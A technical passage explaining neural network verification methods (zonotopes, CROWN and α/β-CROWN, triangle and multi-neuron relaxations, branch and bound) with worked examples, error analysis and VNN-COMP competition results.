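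Zonotope propagation is also a forward method, but it stores more than Xu and colleagues' forward mode, which keeps only a lower and an upper function of the inputs for each neuron. The extra noise symbols allow errors to cancel. For example, let r = ReLU(x) with x in [-1, 1], and let two later neurons compute r + 1 and r + 2. The second minus the first is always 1. The zonotope gives exactly 1 because the symbol for r's error appears in both neurons and cancels. A backward pass also gives exactly 1, because the two weights on r add up to zero. Separate lower and upper functions give only the interval [0.5, 1.5].

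In each layer, the zonotope stores one coefficient for each pair of neuron and noise symbol. The backward pass stores one row for each quantity it bounds, with one entry per neuron in the current layer. These rows are independent, so a verifier with limited memory can process a few at a time. But the zonotope's generators must all be available together, because each neuron's range depends on all of them.

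We can count the multiplications for an MNIST network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and nine margins. The table counts only the products of matrices, in billions, and assumes that all stable ReLUs are on:

| Task | Forward (zonotope) | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| All bounds, 100 unstable ReLUs per layer | 1.68 | 2.59 |
| All bounds, every ReLU unstable | 2.59 | 2.59 |
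| Margins only, with ℓ and u already known | 1.68 | 0.025 |
| All bounds, when the attacker can only change the overall brightness | 0.10 | 1.02 |

(The last two rows also assume 100 unstable ReLUs per layer.) Forward computation is more efficient when there are few inputs and few unstable ReLUs, and backward computation when there are few outputs. This is why Weng and colleagues recommend multiplying from the output side in a related algorithm. Backward computation helps most when the hidden bounds come from another method, such as interval arithmetic. Otherwise it needs a new pass from every hidden layer, so the total time grows with the square of the number of layers, as Salman and colleagues note. It often makes sense to combine the two directions, as Wong and Kolter do when they compute the hidden bounds forward and the margins backward.

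Changing α is much easier in the backward pass. When the pass reaches a ReLU, it has already computed the sign of ν̂, so it can use one slope for the upper line and another for the lower. It can also use a different α for every margin. If ℓ and u stay fixed, trying new values takes only one more pass, or 0.025 billion multiplications in the example. A zonotope uses a single slope at each ReLU, which must be chosen before the later weights are applied, and changing that slope means recomputing every later layer.

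CROWN and DeepPoly use this freedom, and other methods improve α with gradient steps. The freedom to choose α also explains a ranking in *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness. *SoK* rates zonotopes as slightly less tight than methods with separate linear bounds, and rates Wong and Kolter's method as tight as those methods. Their dual can be tighter than a zonotope when α is free, but not with the α they use in practice.

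Computing the hidden bounds takes more computation when α is free. Algorithm 1 can extend its stored arrays from layer to layer only because the fixed α gives the same slope whatever the sign of ν̂. If the slope depends on the sign, each hidden neuron needs two backward passes, one for its upper bound and one for its lower bound. In the example network, computing all the bounds then takes about 5.2 billion multiplications, three times as many as the zonotope needs with 100 unstable ReLUs per layer.

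## What is lost at one ReLU, and how the loss grows with radius and depth

All the error in the zonotope and dual network bounds starts at the unstable ReLUs, and how much each one adds depends on the shape that encloses its graph.

### Four enclosures compared

The table compares four enclosures of a ReLU with input bounds ℓ < 0 < u, first for a balanced neuron and then for two lopsided ones. The range u − ℓ is 4 in every case.

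| Enclosure | Area | ℓ = -2, u = 2 | ℓ = -1, u = 3 | ℓ = -3, u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | −uℓ/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One lower line (CROWN, DeepPoly) | min(u, −ℓ)·(u − ℓ)/2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Parallelogram (DeepZ, Fast-Lin) | −uℓ | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Box (intervals) | u·(u − ℓ) | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The parallelogram always has twice the area of the triangle. The two shapes share their upper side, and the triangle's remaining corner, (0, 0), lies on the parallelogram's lower side, so they have the same base and height.

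The other ratios depend on where zero falls between ℓ and u. For a neuron with ℓ = -0.1 and u = 3.9, the triangle has area 0.195 and the shape with one lower line has area 0.2, so dropping a side adds almost no area. The parallelogram has area 0.39 and the box 15.6. The box is so much larger because this neuron is nearly always on, so its output follows its input closely, and a box leaves out this dependence. If we swap the ends, so that ℓ = -3.9 and u = 0.1, the neuron is nearly always off and the box's area falls to 0.4, about the same as the parallelogram's.

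The shape with the smaller area can still have the larger error at some inputs. The parallelogram has the same height, −uℓ/(u − ℓ), at every input, which is 1 for the balanced neuron. The height of the shape with one lower line grows from zero at one end of the input range to min(u, −ℓ) at the other, which is 2 for the balanced neuron. Neither shape contains the other, so either can give the better final bound.

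### One lower line, with slope 0 or 1

The triangle has two lower sides, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ. As Singh and colleagues explain in their description of DeepPoly, keeping both is impractical for a verifier that works by substitution, because the number of bounds can grow exponentially. In the running example, o is the sum of two ReLU outputs, so using either lower side for each gives four lower bounds on o: 0, p1, p2 and p1 + p2. A neuron with positive weights on 100 unstable ReLUs would have 2¹⁰⁰ lower bounds.

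DeepPoly keeps the triangle's top side and a single lower line through the origin, z ≥ α·ẑ. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which uses the same shape. No zonotope can reproduce this shape, because every zonotope has a centre of symmetry and a triangle does not.

Any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, and both methods choose the one that leaves the least area between the line and the ReLU's graph. That area is α·ℓ²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)·u²/2 to the right. The total is linear in α, so it is smallest either at α = 0, where it equals u²/2, or at α = 1, where it equals ℓ²/2. They therefore choose slope 1 if u is larger than −ℓ and slope 0 if it is smaller.

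In the running example, u and −ℓ are both 2, so the two slopes tie. DeepPoly then uses slope 0, which gives o the range [0, 3], the same range as the linear program gives.

CROWN's published rule breaks the tie with slope 1 instead, which gives a lower bound of -2, below the zonotope's -1.

Like zonotopes, slope 1 also allows negative outputs that the ReLU can't produce. For the neuron with ℓ = -1 and u = 3, it gives an output range of [-1, 3], compared with [-0.75, 3] for the parallelogram. Singh and colleagues point out that DeepPoly can't record 0 as the lower end here, because its analysis requires the recorded range to contain every value the two lines allow.

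The area rule works well on average on real networks. Zhang and colleagues searched for the largest radius they could certify against a random rival class, averaged over 100 test images. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the radius rose by 21%, from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin's parallelograms to 0.00997 with CROWN's area rule. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it rose by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. CROWN took about twice as long as Fast-Lin.

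### Searching for better slopes

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the area rule with a search, now called α-CROWN. The backward pass is differentiable, so the search can compute how the final bound changes with each slope α. It repeatedly adjusts the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound, keeping each one between 0 and 1. Every setting in that range gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any step.

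If ℓ and u stay fixed, the best possible α gives the same bound as the linear program. But ℓ and u depend on the slopes in earlier layers, which Xu and colleagues also optimise. The resulting bound can be tighter than that of a linear program that keeps its original ℓ and u.

Adding w = ReLU(o) − o to the example shows how. Since o is never negative, w is always 0. The fixed slope that Wong and Kolter use gives bounds of [-1, 3] on o, so the new ReLU looks unstable. The zonotope then bounds w to [-0.75, 1], and a linear program with the same ℓ and u bounds it to [0, 0.75].

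Now let both first-layer ReLUs use a lower slope of α when we compute the bounds on o. The lower bound on o is −2α, and the linear program's upper bound on w becomes 6α/(3 + 2α). This is 0.75 at α = 0.5 and falls steadily to 0 as α does. At α = 0 the bounds show that the new ReLU is always on, and w is exactly 0. (Solving a separate linear program for the lower bound on o would achieve the same, but a verifier would have to do this for every hidden neuron.)

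### When intervals beat zonotopes

In the running example, intervals gave the better lower bound on o because they cut off every ReLU output at zero, and zonotopes gave the better upper bound because they keep correlations. Which effect matters more depends on the network.

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, compared the methods on networks where intervals do unusually well. Each network approximates a wavy function of one input, sin x + 0.3·sin 3x + 0.05·x, by subtracting the output of one subnetwork from that of another. Within each subnetwork, all weights are non-negative and all activation functions are increasing. The table gives the size of each enclosure divided by the size of the range found by sampling, at radius 0.05, so 1 would be a perfect score:

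| Layers | Intervals | Zonotope | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

Inside a subnetwork, raising the input never lowers any neuron, so all neurons reach their upper bounds at the same input. Interval bounds are therefore exact within each subnetwork and lose precision only in the final subtraction. Zonotopes and CROWN add error at every layer, so they get worse with depth. The improvement in the interval column comes from how the trained subnetworks happened to divide the function between them. α-CROWN stayed almost exact throughout, but at eight layers it took 80 times as long as CROWN.

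Ordinary networks mix positive and negative weights, and intervals usually do much worse on them.

### How an error travels through later layers

Later weights can magnify the error introduced at a ReLU. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) bounds the total error when each unstable ReLU is relaxed to a parallelogram. The final bound differs from the true value by at most a sum over the unstable ReLUs, where each term is the height of the ReLU's parallelogram times the absolute weight that connects the ReLU to the output in the relaxed network.

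A chain of single neurons can reach this limit. Suppose x ranges over [-1, 1] and passes through a ReLU, then through ten layers that each double the value, with a ReLU between each layer and the next. The true output range is [0, 1024], and interval bounds give it exactly. When the parallelogram method uses ℓ and u from those intervals, only the first ReLU is unstable, and its parallelogram has height 0.5. The ten layers multiply this height by 1024, so the method's lower bound on the output is -512.

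DeepZ computes its own ℓ and u, which are looser here, but its lower bound is better, at about -93. The interval bounds prove that every later ReLU is always on, so the spurious negative values pass through them unchanged. DeepZ treats the same ReLUs as unstable and multiplies those values by slopes below 1. With parallelograms, tighter ℓ and u for the hidden neurons can therefore worsen the final bound, unless the verifier also uses them to exclude the impossible values. Tang's algorithm does this by keeping the tighter of the interval and linear bounds at each neuron, which gives the exact range for this chain.

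Tang also proves that the error can either vanish or explode with depth. The proof assumes layers of d neurons with no biases, in which every weight is 1/dᵖ. Each layer then multiplies the error by d¹⁻ᵖ, so the error shrinks if p is above 1 and grows if p is below 1. The true outputs grow or shrink by the same factor, so the error from the first layer stays the same relative to the true range. The relative error grows only if something else happens, such as large values cancelling each other or more ReLUs becoming unstable.

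Loose bounds cause this second problem. A neuron with bounds of ±r gets a parallelogram of height r/2. If earlier errors widen the bounds by 10%, the height grows by 10% and the area by 21%. A stable neuron whose true range comes close to zero may become unstable and add error of its own, as ReLU(o) did above. The extra error then widens the bounds in the next layer, where the same thing happens again.

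### Why a larger radius costs more than its share

A rough calculation for the first hidden layer shows how the loss depends on the radius. Suppose a pre-activation has the value m at the centre of the ball and can move by up to r in either direction, where r is proportional to ε. The ReLU is unstable if |m| is less than r, and its parallelogram then has height

(r² − m²)/(2r)

Doubling ε doubles r. If the values of m are spread evenly around zero, this doubles both the number of unstable neurons and the average height of their parallelograms, so the total height quadruples. As long as the network stays roughly linear, the true output range only about doubles, so the relative error doubles. Deeper layers start from these wider bounds and add to the loss.

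Wong and Kolter showed the effect on the same kind of random network they had used to test intervals. The network had only two inputs, so they could sample the ball densely and draw the true set of outputs inside the convex outer bound. At ε = 0.05 the bound fitted the true set closely, but at ε = 0.25 it was much too large. They likewise attribute this to the larger radius, which makes more ReLUs unstable and allows each relaxation more freedom. By the rough calculation above, a fivefold increase in radius would multiply the first layer's loss by 25.

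The intervals more than 600 times too wide came from one of these networks at the smaller radius. Few ReLUs are unstable at ε = 0.05, so the network is close to affine on the ball and the convex bound relaxes little. But intervals still lose correlations at every affine layer.

These pictures show untrained networks, and Wong and Kolter warn against reading too much into them. Fingerhut and colleagues report zonotope sizes for ordinary trained networks that approximate the same wavy function. At radius 0.05, the zonotope was 1.08 times as large as the sampled range for networks with two layers, 1.14 times for four and 1.38 times for eight. On the eight-layer networks, increasing the radius a hundredfold made the zonotope about 1,200 times as large.

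### Feeding a zonotope back into the network

These errors look modest for a single pass, but some applications need many passes. A network that predicts the next state of a physical system can predict further ahead if we feed its output back in as input. A verifier can enclose all the states the system might reach by feeding each output set back in as the next input set.

In October 2026, Fingerhut and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind with two tanks, one of which drains into the other. The state consists of the two fill levels, the inflow is constant, and each step covers four seconds. They trained three networks with three layers and three with eight. They started each network from 20 sets of radius 0.2 (measured after rescaling the inputs to a standard spread), giving 60 runs of up to 40 steps at each depth. After each step, they reduced the number of generators in the output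 zonotope and used the result as the next input. They measured the zonotope's size as the sum of the side lengths of the smallest box around it, and compared it with 2,000 sampled trajectories.

With three layers, every enclosure stayed finite. The zonotope was 1.3 times as large as the sampled set at first and 4.3 times as large after 33 steps, with a peak of 6.9. With eight layers, the median size passed 10⁶ after eleven steps and reached 2.9 × 10³⁷ after 30. In 26 of the 60 runs, the numbers grew until the computation failed. Meanwhile, the set of sampled states shrank by more than four orders of magnitude.

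The total number of layers doesn't explain the difference, since 11 steps through eight layers make 88 layers and 33 steps through three layers make 99. The difference more likely depends on how much error the relaxation adds in each pass. The system shrinks the set at each step, which nearly offsets a small error. A larger error makes the next input set larger, so more neurons become unstable and the following pass adds even more error. The individual runs fit this explanation. Of the 60 runs with eight layers, 41 exceeded a size of 1,000 and the other 19 stayed below 10, so none levelled off in between.

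Dropping generators also enlarges a zonotope, so the team checked whether this had caused the explosion. They repeated the eight-layer test with up to ten times as many generators for both the tanks and a pendulum. The zonotopes were about a tenth as large after 20 steps, but the median step at which they became more than 100 times too large did not change for either system.

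## What is lost between neurons, and how verifiers recover it

In the running example, the triangles give an upper bound of only 3 on o, while the true maximum is 2. Enclosing each neuron separately cannot close this gap, because the triangles are already the tightest convex enclosures of the individual neurons.

The linear program reaches 3 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where p1 = p2 = 1 and each triangle allows an output of 1.5. The point (1, 1.5) lies on the triangle's top side, three quarters of the way from (-2, 0) to (2, 2). We can read it as an average over cases, with the pre-activation at 2 in three quarters of them and at -2 in the rest. If this holds for both neurons, then p1 and p2 must both equal 2 in at least half of the cases. No input allows this, because p1 + p2 ≤ 2, but the linear program enforces that constraint only on the averages.

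### One joint inequality

To rule out these impossible cases, we can relax both neurons together over the diamond of pairs (p1, p2) that real inputs produce. With r1 and r2 again standing for the two ReLU outputs, every point of the diamond satisfies

r1 + r2 ≤ 0.5·(p1 + p2) + 1

The inequality holds because the left side is a convex function of p1 and p2 and the right side is affine. If a convex function does not exceed an affine one at the corners of a polygon, it does not exceed it inside. Here the two sides are equal at every corner, with value 2 at (2, 0) and (0, 2) and value 0 at (-2, 0) and (0, -2).

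Adding the top sides of the two triangles gives the same inequality with a constant of 2 instead of 1. Since p1 + p2 = 2·x1, the joint inequality gives o ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2. The guaranteed margin for the claim that o stays below 2.5 rises from -0.5 to its exact value of 0.5, which proves the claim.

The joint relaxation is slightly simpler than the two triangles. In the four dimensions of p1, p2, r1 and r2, the smallest convex set containing the true values has five corners and five faces. Four faces are the lower sides of the triangles (r1 ≥ 0, r1 ≥ p1, r2 ≥ 0 and r2 ≥ p2). The fifth is the joint inequality, which makes the upper sides of both triangles redundant.

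### The limit that layer-wise relaxations share

Salman and colleagues studied all methods that replace each activation function separately with convex constraints on its input and output. For ReLUs with given ℓ and u, none of these methods can give tighter bounds than the triangle linear program.

Salman and colleagues proved that a dual that keeps the exact equation z = max(0, ẑ) has the same best bound as the triangle relaxation. This dual multiplies any difference between z and max(0, ẑ) by a weight and adds the result to the objective. It then minimises each neuron's share of the total separately, with ẑ anywhere between ℓ and u. Each share is a linear function on the ReLU's graph, and a linear function has the same minimum on a set as on the set's convex hull, which in this case is the triangle. The same argument applies to sigmoids, tanh and max pooling over separate windows.

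Their large experiment tested how much this limit matters in practice. Besides the linear programs and the fast dual pass, they ran an exact integer-programming search with a limit of one hour per problem, and an attack called PGD, which follows the gradient to look for adversarial examples. The table gives error rates on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Training | Radius ε | Found by attack | Exact search | Linear program | Fast dual |
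|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| With the dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| With the dual bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

(Where the exact search ran out of time on some images, it gives only a range for the true error.)

For the network trained against attacks, exact search brings the certified error at least 27 points below the linear program's figure, and no layer-wise relaxation can recover that difference. By contrast, for the networks trained with the dual bound, the linear program's figure is within three points of the true error at ε = 0.1, where exact search finished on every image.

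The team also used ten images per dataset to search for the largest radius each method could certify. On MNIST networks trained normally or against attacks, PGD found adversarial examples only at radii 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified ones. Part of that gap may be due to PGD, which is not guaranteed to find the nearest adversarial example.

Relaxing each neuron over its own interval loses correlations within the layer. Salman and colleagues name this as a third source of looseness, in addition to loose values of ℓ and u and the error at each unstable ReLU. A method that improves on any of the three can get past the limit.

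### Constraints on groups of neurons

The joint inequality for the example is a small case of k-ReLU, which Singh, Ganvir and colleagues proposed in 2019. For a group of k neurons in the same layer, the method works as follows:

1. Bound the pre-activations jointly, for instance by bounding their sums and differences as well as each value. In the example, the bounds on p1 + p2 and p1 − p2 give the diamond.
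2. Cut this region into pieces according to which ReLUs are on. There are up to 2ᵏ pieces.
3. Compute the outputs on each piece. This step is exact, because every ReLU is linear there.
4. Take the convex hull of all the pieces together and add its inequalities to the linear program.

The time needed to compute the hull grows quickly with k, because the hull has 2k dimensions and may have very many faces. A layer with 1,000 unstable neurons also contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, so a verifier has to select groups heuristically. PRIMA, which followed in 2021, computes approximate hulls. These are slightly larger than the exact ones but still sound, and they take much less time to compute, so the verifier can use more groups.

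Semidefinite programming can also represent interactions within a layer. It rewrites each ReLU as a quadratic constraint and relaxes the products of neuron values. Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation can be tighter, for example when a layer has only one neuron.

### Tighter inequalities for a single neuron

Verifiers can also recover the lost precision without grouping neurons. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) relate a neuron's output directly to the values that enter its weighted sum. The triangle relates the output only to the pre-activation, so it gives the same output bounds for the many different inputs that share a pre-activation.

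For the first ReLU in the example, the smallest convex set over the square of inputs has two upper inequalities:

r1 ≤ x1 + 1 and r1 ≤ x2 + 1

The triangle's top side, r1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1, is just the average of the two. For the second ReLU, the inequalities are r2 ≤ x1 + 1 and r2 ≤ 1 − x2. Now take one from each neuron:

o = r1 + r2 ≤ (x2 + 1) + (1 − x2) = 2

This is the exact maximum, although neither inequality includes the other neuron. Both contain x2, and the linear program can connect them through that shared input.

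The general rule covers any neuron y = ReLU(w·x + b) whose inputs each lie in a known interval. Let aᵢ be the end of input i's interval at which wᵢ·xᵢ is smallest, and dᵢ the end at which it is largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their ends aᵢ and all others are at dᵢ. Choose I and one further input h so that ℓ(I) is at least 0, but moving h to its end aₕ as well makes the pre-activation negative. Then

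y ≤ Σ wᵢ·(xᵢ − aᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(xₕ − aₕ)/(dₕ − aₕ)

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. Together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ w·x + b and the input intervals, all the inequalities of this form describe the convex hull exactly.

For the first ReLU in the example, I = {x1} and h = x2 give ℓ(I) = 0 and the inequality r1 ≤ x1 + 1. Swapping the two inputs gives the other inequality. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a neuron with 20 inputs can have more than 1.8 million. But a verifier never has to list them, because it can take time proportional to the number of inputs to find the one that a proposed solution violates most.

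Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this idea. OptC2V solves a linear program, adding violated inequalities as needed. FastC2V uses no solver and instead substitutes bounds backwards through the network, as DeepPoly does, but adapts the upper bounds by choosing among the new inequalities. In their tests, FastC2V verified more images than solving the triangle linear program exactly did, and on several networks the two verifiers certified more images than kPoly, which implements k-ReLU.

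The new inequalities still do not capture some of the correlation after the first layer. They are exact for each neuron in the first layer because an ℓ∞ ball is a box. In later layers, a neuron's inputs are ReLU outputs, which usually fill only part of their box. In the example, the two ReLU outputs fill a triangle with half the area of their box.

### Zonotopes inside a dual problem

A zonotope already records correlations within a layer, but DeepZ stops using them when it encloses each ReLU in a parallelogram. Jordan and colleagues use these correlations in ZonoDual, which combines zonotopes with Lagrangian decomposition.

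Lagrangian decomposition splits the network between layers by keeping two copies of each vector of pre-activations, one as the output of the layer before and one as the input to the ReLUs that follow. It drops the constraint that the copies be equal and adds their differences, weighted by Lagrange multipliers, to the objective. The problem then separates into one small minimisation per layer. By weak duality, any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and a verifier improves the multipliers with gradient steps.

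Earlier methods of this type let the ReLUs' copy range over a box. In the running example, setting all the Lagrange multipliers to zero then gives an upper bound of 4 on o, the same as interval arithmetic. The best multipliers lower the bound to 3, the linear program's value. Restricting the copy to the diamond gives a bound of 2 even when all the multipliers are zero.

The small minimisations are no longer easy. Jordan and colleagues prove that each one is equivalent to verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard. They therefore divide a layer's neurons into pairs and keep only the correlations within each pair. A pair's zonotope is a polygon with at most two corners per generator. The minimum must lie at a corner, at a point where the polygon's edge crosses an axis, or at the origin, so the verifier can check all of these. Once it has found good Lagrange multipliers, it can merge pairs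 into groups of up to 20 neurons and use an integer-programming solver to compute a final, tighter bound.

On a six-layer MNIST network with 5,196 neurons, a version that recomputed the bounds of every hidden neuron averaged 52 seconds per image, compared with 2,132 for linear programming, and gave tighter results. When the methods bounded only the final margin, linear programming was faster, taking 5 seconds compared with 11.

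### Splitting unstable neurons

While all these methods relax the ReLUs more cleverly, branch and bound removes relaxations. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem in two, with one subproblem for the inputs that switch the neuron on and another for those that switch it off. The neuron is stable in each subproblem, so it needs no triangle. If the bound for a subproblem is good enough, the verifier is finished with it; otherwise it splits another neuron.

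In the example, splitting p1 alone doesn't prove that o is at most 2.5. With p1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU passes its input through, but p2 can still be anywhere in [-2, 2]. The upper bound is then 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 at the input (1, 1). That case needs a further split:

| Case | Upper bound on o | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | split p1 |
| p1 ≤ 0 | 2 | none, proved |
| p1 ≥ 0 | 3 | split p2 |
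| p1 ≥ 0 and p2 ≥ 0 | 2 | none, proved |
| p1 ≥ 0 and p2 ≤ 0 | 2 | none, proved |

The proof needs three cases, compared with four for the full enumeration in the first section. The saving is tiny here, but in a large network one good bound can settle an enormous number of on/off patterns at once. In the worst case, the number of cases still doubles with each unstable neuron.

A fast bounding method also has to use the condition that defines each case. Suppose we want a lower bound on o where p1 ≥ 0. There o = p1 + r2, and r2 is never negative, so o ≥ p1 = x1 + x2. If we now let the inputs range over the whole square, this gives only o ≥ -2. The input that produces -2 is (-1, -1), which doesn't belong to the case at all. To use the condition, multiply p1 ≥ 0 by a number β ≥ 0 and subtract:

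o ≥ p1 − β·p1 = (1 − β)·(x1 + x2) ≥ −2·|1 − β|

At β = 1 the bound is 0, which is exact. This bound also follows from weak duality, with β as the multiplier of the splitting condition. β-CROWN builds these multipliers into the backward pass, so it can bound many cases in parallel on a GPU without a linear programming solver.

A verifier can also split the input region. If we cut the example's square in half at x2 = 0, the triangles bound o by about 2.67 on each half. Cutting the square into quarters lowers the bound to 2.4, which is enough. Splitting inputs suits control systems with only a few inputs, but halving one pixel's range changes little when an image has 784 pixels. PyRAT, the zonotope verifier from Lemesle and colleagues, offers a choice of branch-and-bound strategies. In competition, it splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

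Jordan and colleagues compared several of these approaches by the share of MNIST images they verified. The table shows three of their five networks, with the time per image in brackets:

| Network | Radius ε | CROWN | Decomposition with boxes | ZonoDual | PRIMA | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100, fully connected | 0.026 | 16.0% (1 s) | 19.8% (7 s) | 28.5% (24 s) | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) |
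| 8×200, fully connected | 0.015 | 25.9% (6 s) | 27.4% (17 s) | 29.7% (26 s) | 62.4% (395 s) | 73.5% (95 s) |
| Small convolutional | 0.12 | 15.8% (3 s) | 16.6% (6 s) | 52.6% (38 s) | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) |

Jordan and colleagues took the figures for CROWN, PRIMA and β-CROWN from an earlier paper, so the times are only roughly comparable. β-CROWN still verified the most on every network and was faster than PRIMA. They ran ZonoDual without branching and doubted that adding it would let them overtake β-CROWN. Branch and bound may have to solve millions of small problems, and β-CROWN's bound takes very little time for each.

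### The verification competitions

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, which combines β-CROWN with optimised slopes, won every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Lemesle and colleagues. It won again in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and in July 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

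| Verifier | Main technique | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | backward linear bounds, branch and bound | 1 | 1 | 2344.0 |
| vibecheck | mixture, including zonotopes and optimised slopes | – | 2 | 2278.6 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 3 | 3 | 1813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | search methods from logic solvers | 2 | 4 | 1725.5 |
| NNV | star sets (zonotopes with added constraints) | 5 | 5 | 1149.5 |
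| CORA | zonotopes, input and neuron splitting | 4 | 6 | 1055.5 |
| SuperSimple | CROWN and optimised slopes, no splitting | – | 9 | 665.3 |

The best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks in the main track gets 100 points, so the highest possible score is 2,400. A low score can mean that a tool skipped many benchmarks. CORA, for example, entered only 13, so it is hard to judge its zonotopes from its rank.

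SuperSimple is a more useful comparison. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered it as a deliberately simple baseline. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and stops without an answer if none of these settles the question. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The gap was much smaller on false properties, where SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182. Most of α,β-CROWN's extra proofs probably come from branch and bound and from cutting planes, which are additional inequalities that can involve several neurons. Some of the difference must have other causes, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

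The runner-up in 2026 was vibecheck, a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164.

A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. A false proof is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the low number of recorded errors (one for α,β-CROWN, none for vibecheck or PyRAT) is weaker evidence of soundness than it looks. One benchmark addresses this by hiding counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find.

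Branch and bound also still runs out of time on some images. To prepare a benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six networks trained for certification, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, enough to leave the ranking of networks uncertain. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the verifier certified 66.04% of images for one network and 60.28% for a wider version of it. But it left 6.58% undecided for the first and 14.33% for the second, so the wider network may be more robust.

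### Functions that no network makes easy

The difficulty of a proof depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. Another competition benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked instead whether any given function can be computed by a network for which the relaxation is exact.

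They call an analysis precise if it returns the true range of the function on every box of inputs. For piecewise linear functions of one input, they found the following:

| Functions of one input | Intervals | Triangle | Multi-neuron relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | yes | yes | yes |
| Convex | not all | yes | yes |
| Any | not all | open in 2023 | yes, with a single layer |

Intervals can give exact bounds for monotone functions because two ReLUs in a row can cut off a range at both ends. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. For x in [-2, 3], the inner ReLU has range [0, 3], the outer one has range [0, 1], and the output has range [0, 1], which is exact. Adding up such steps gives any monotone piecewise linear function.

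Interval arithmetic bounds the absolute value, written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x in [-1, 1], by [0, 2] instead of [0, 1]. An earlier proof shows that no other network for the absolute value gets exact interval bounds on every box. The triangle relaxation does give [0, 1], because its upper bounds on the two ReLUs, (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to exactly 1.

With two or more inputs, the triangle fails too. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has a precise triangle analysis. The obvious network is y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, the triangle's top side lets the ReLU equal 0.5·(x − y) + 0.5, so the output can reach 1.5 at x = y = 1. Adding two ReLUs that cap the output at 1 would fix the bound on this box, but on the smaller box where both inputs lie in [0, 0.5], the bound would still be 0.75 instead of 0.5.

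The failure is surprising because max(x, y) is such a simple function. It never decreases when an input grows, so evaluating it at two corners of any box gives its exact range there. The theorem also covers only relaxations that use only the pre-activation. The inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues include ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y on the unit square, which gives the correct maximum of 1.

Relaxing groups of neurons together helps, but it doesn't remove the limit. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that multi-neuron relaxations, too, are incomplete for general ReLU networks, which they call a universal convex barrier.

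A small network shows how this can happen. Let x range over [-1, 1], and let the first layer output x and a = ReLU(x). Let the rest of the network compute

y = 1 − |x| − |a − 0.5|

The true maximum of y is 0.5. The convex hull of the first layer's outputs contains the point x = 0, a = 0.5, which is halfway between the outputs for x = -1 and x = 1 and gives y = 1. A verifier that passes on only this hull cannot prove an upper bound below 1, even if it treats the later layers exactly.

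Mao and colleagues give two ways to make multi-neuron relaxations complete again. One is to add a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs to the network, which does not work for single-neuron relaxations. The other is to divide the inputs into convex pieces, though single-neuron relaxations need more pieces. In the small network, one cut at x = 0 is enough for the first layer. The layer is affine on each half, so its outputs there form a line segment and the hull adds no false points.

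## Zonotopes extended with constraints, polynomials and paired networks

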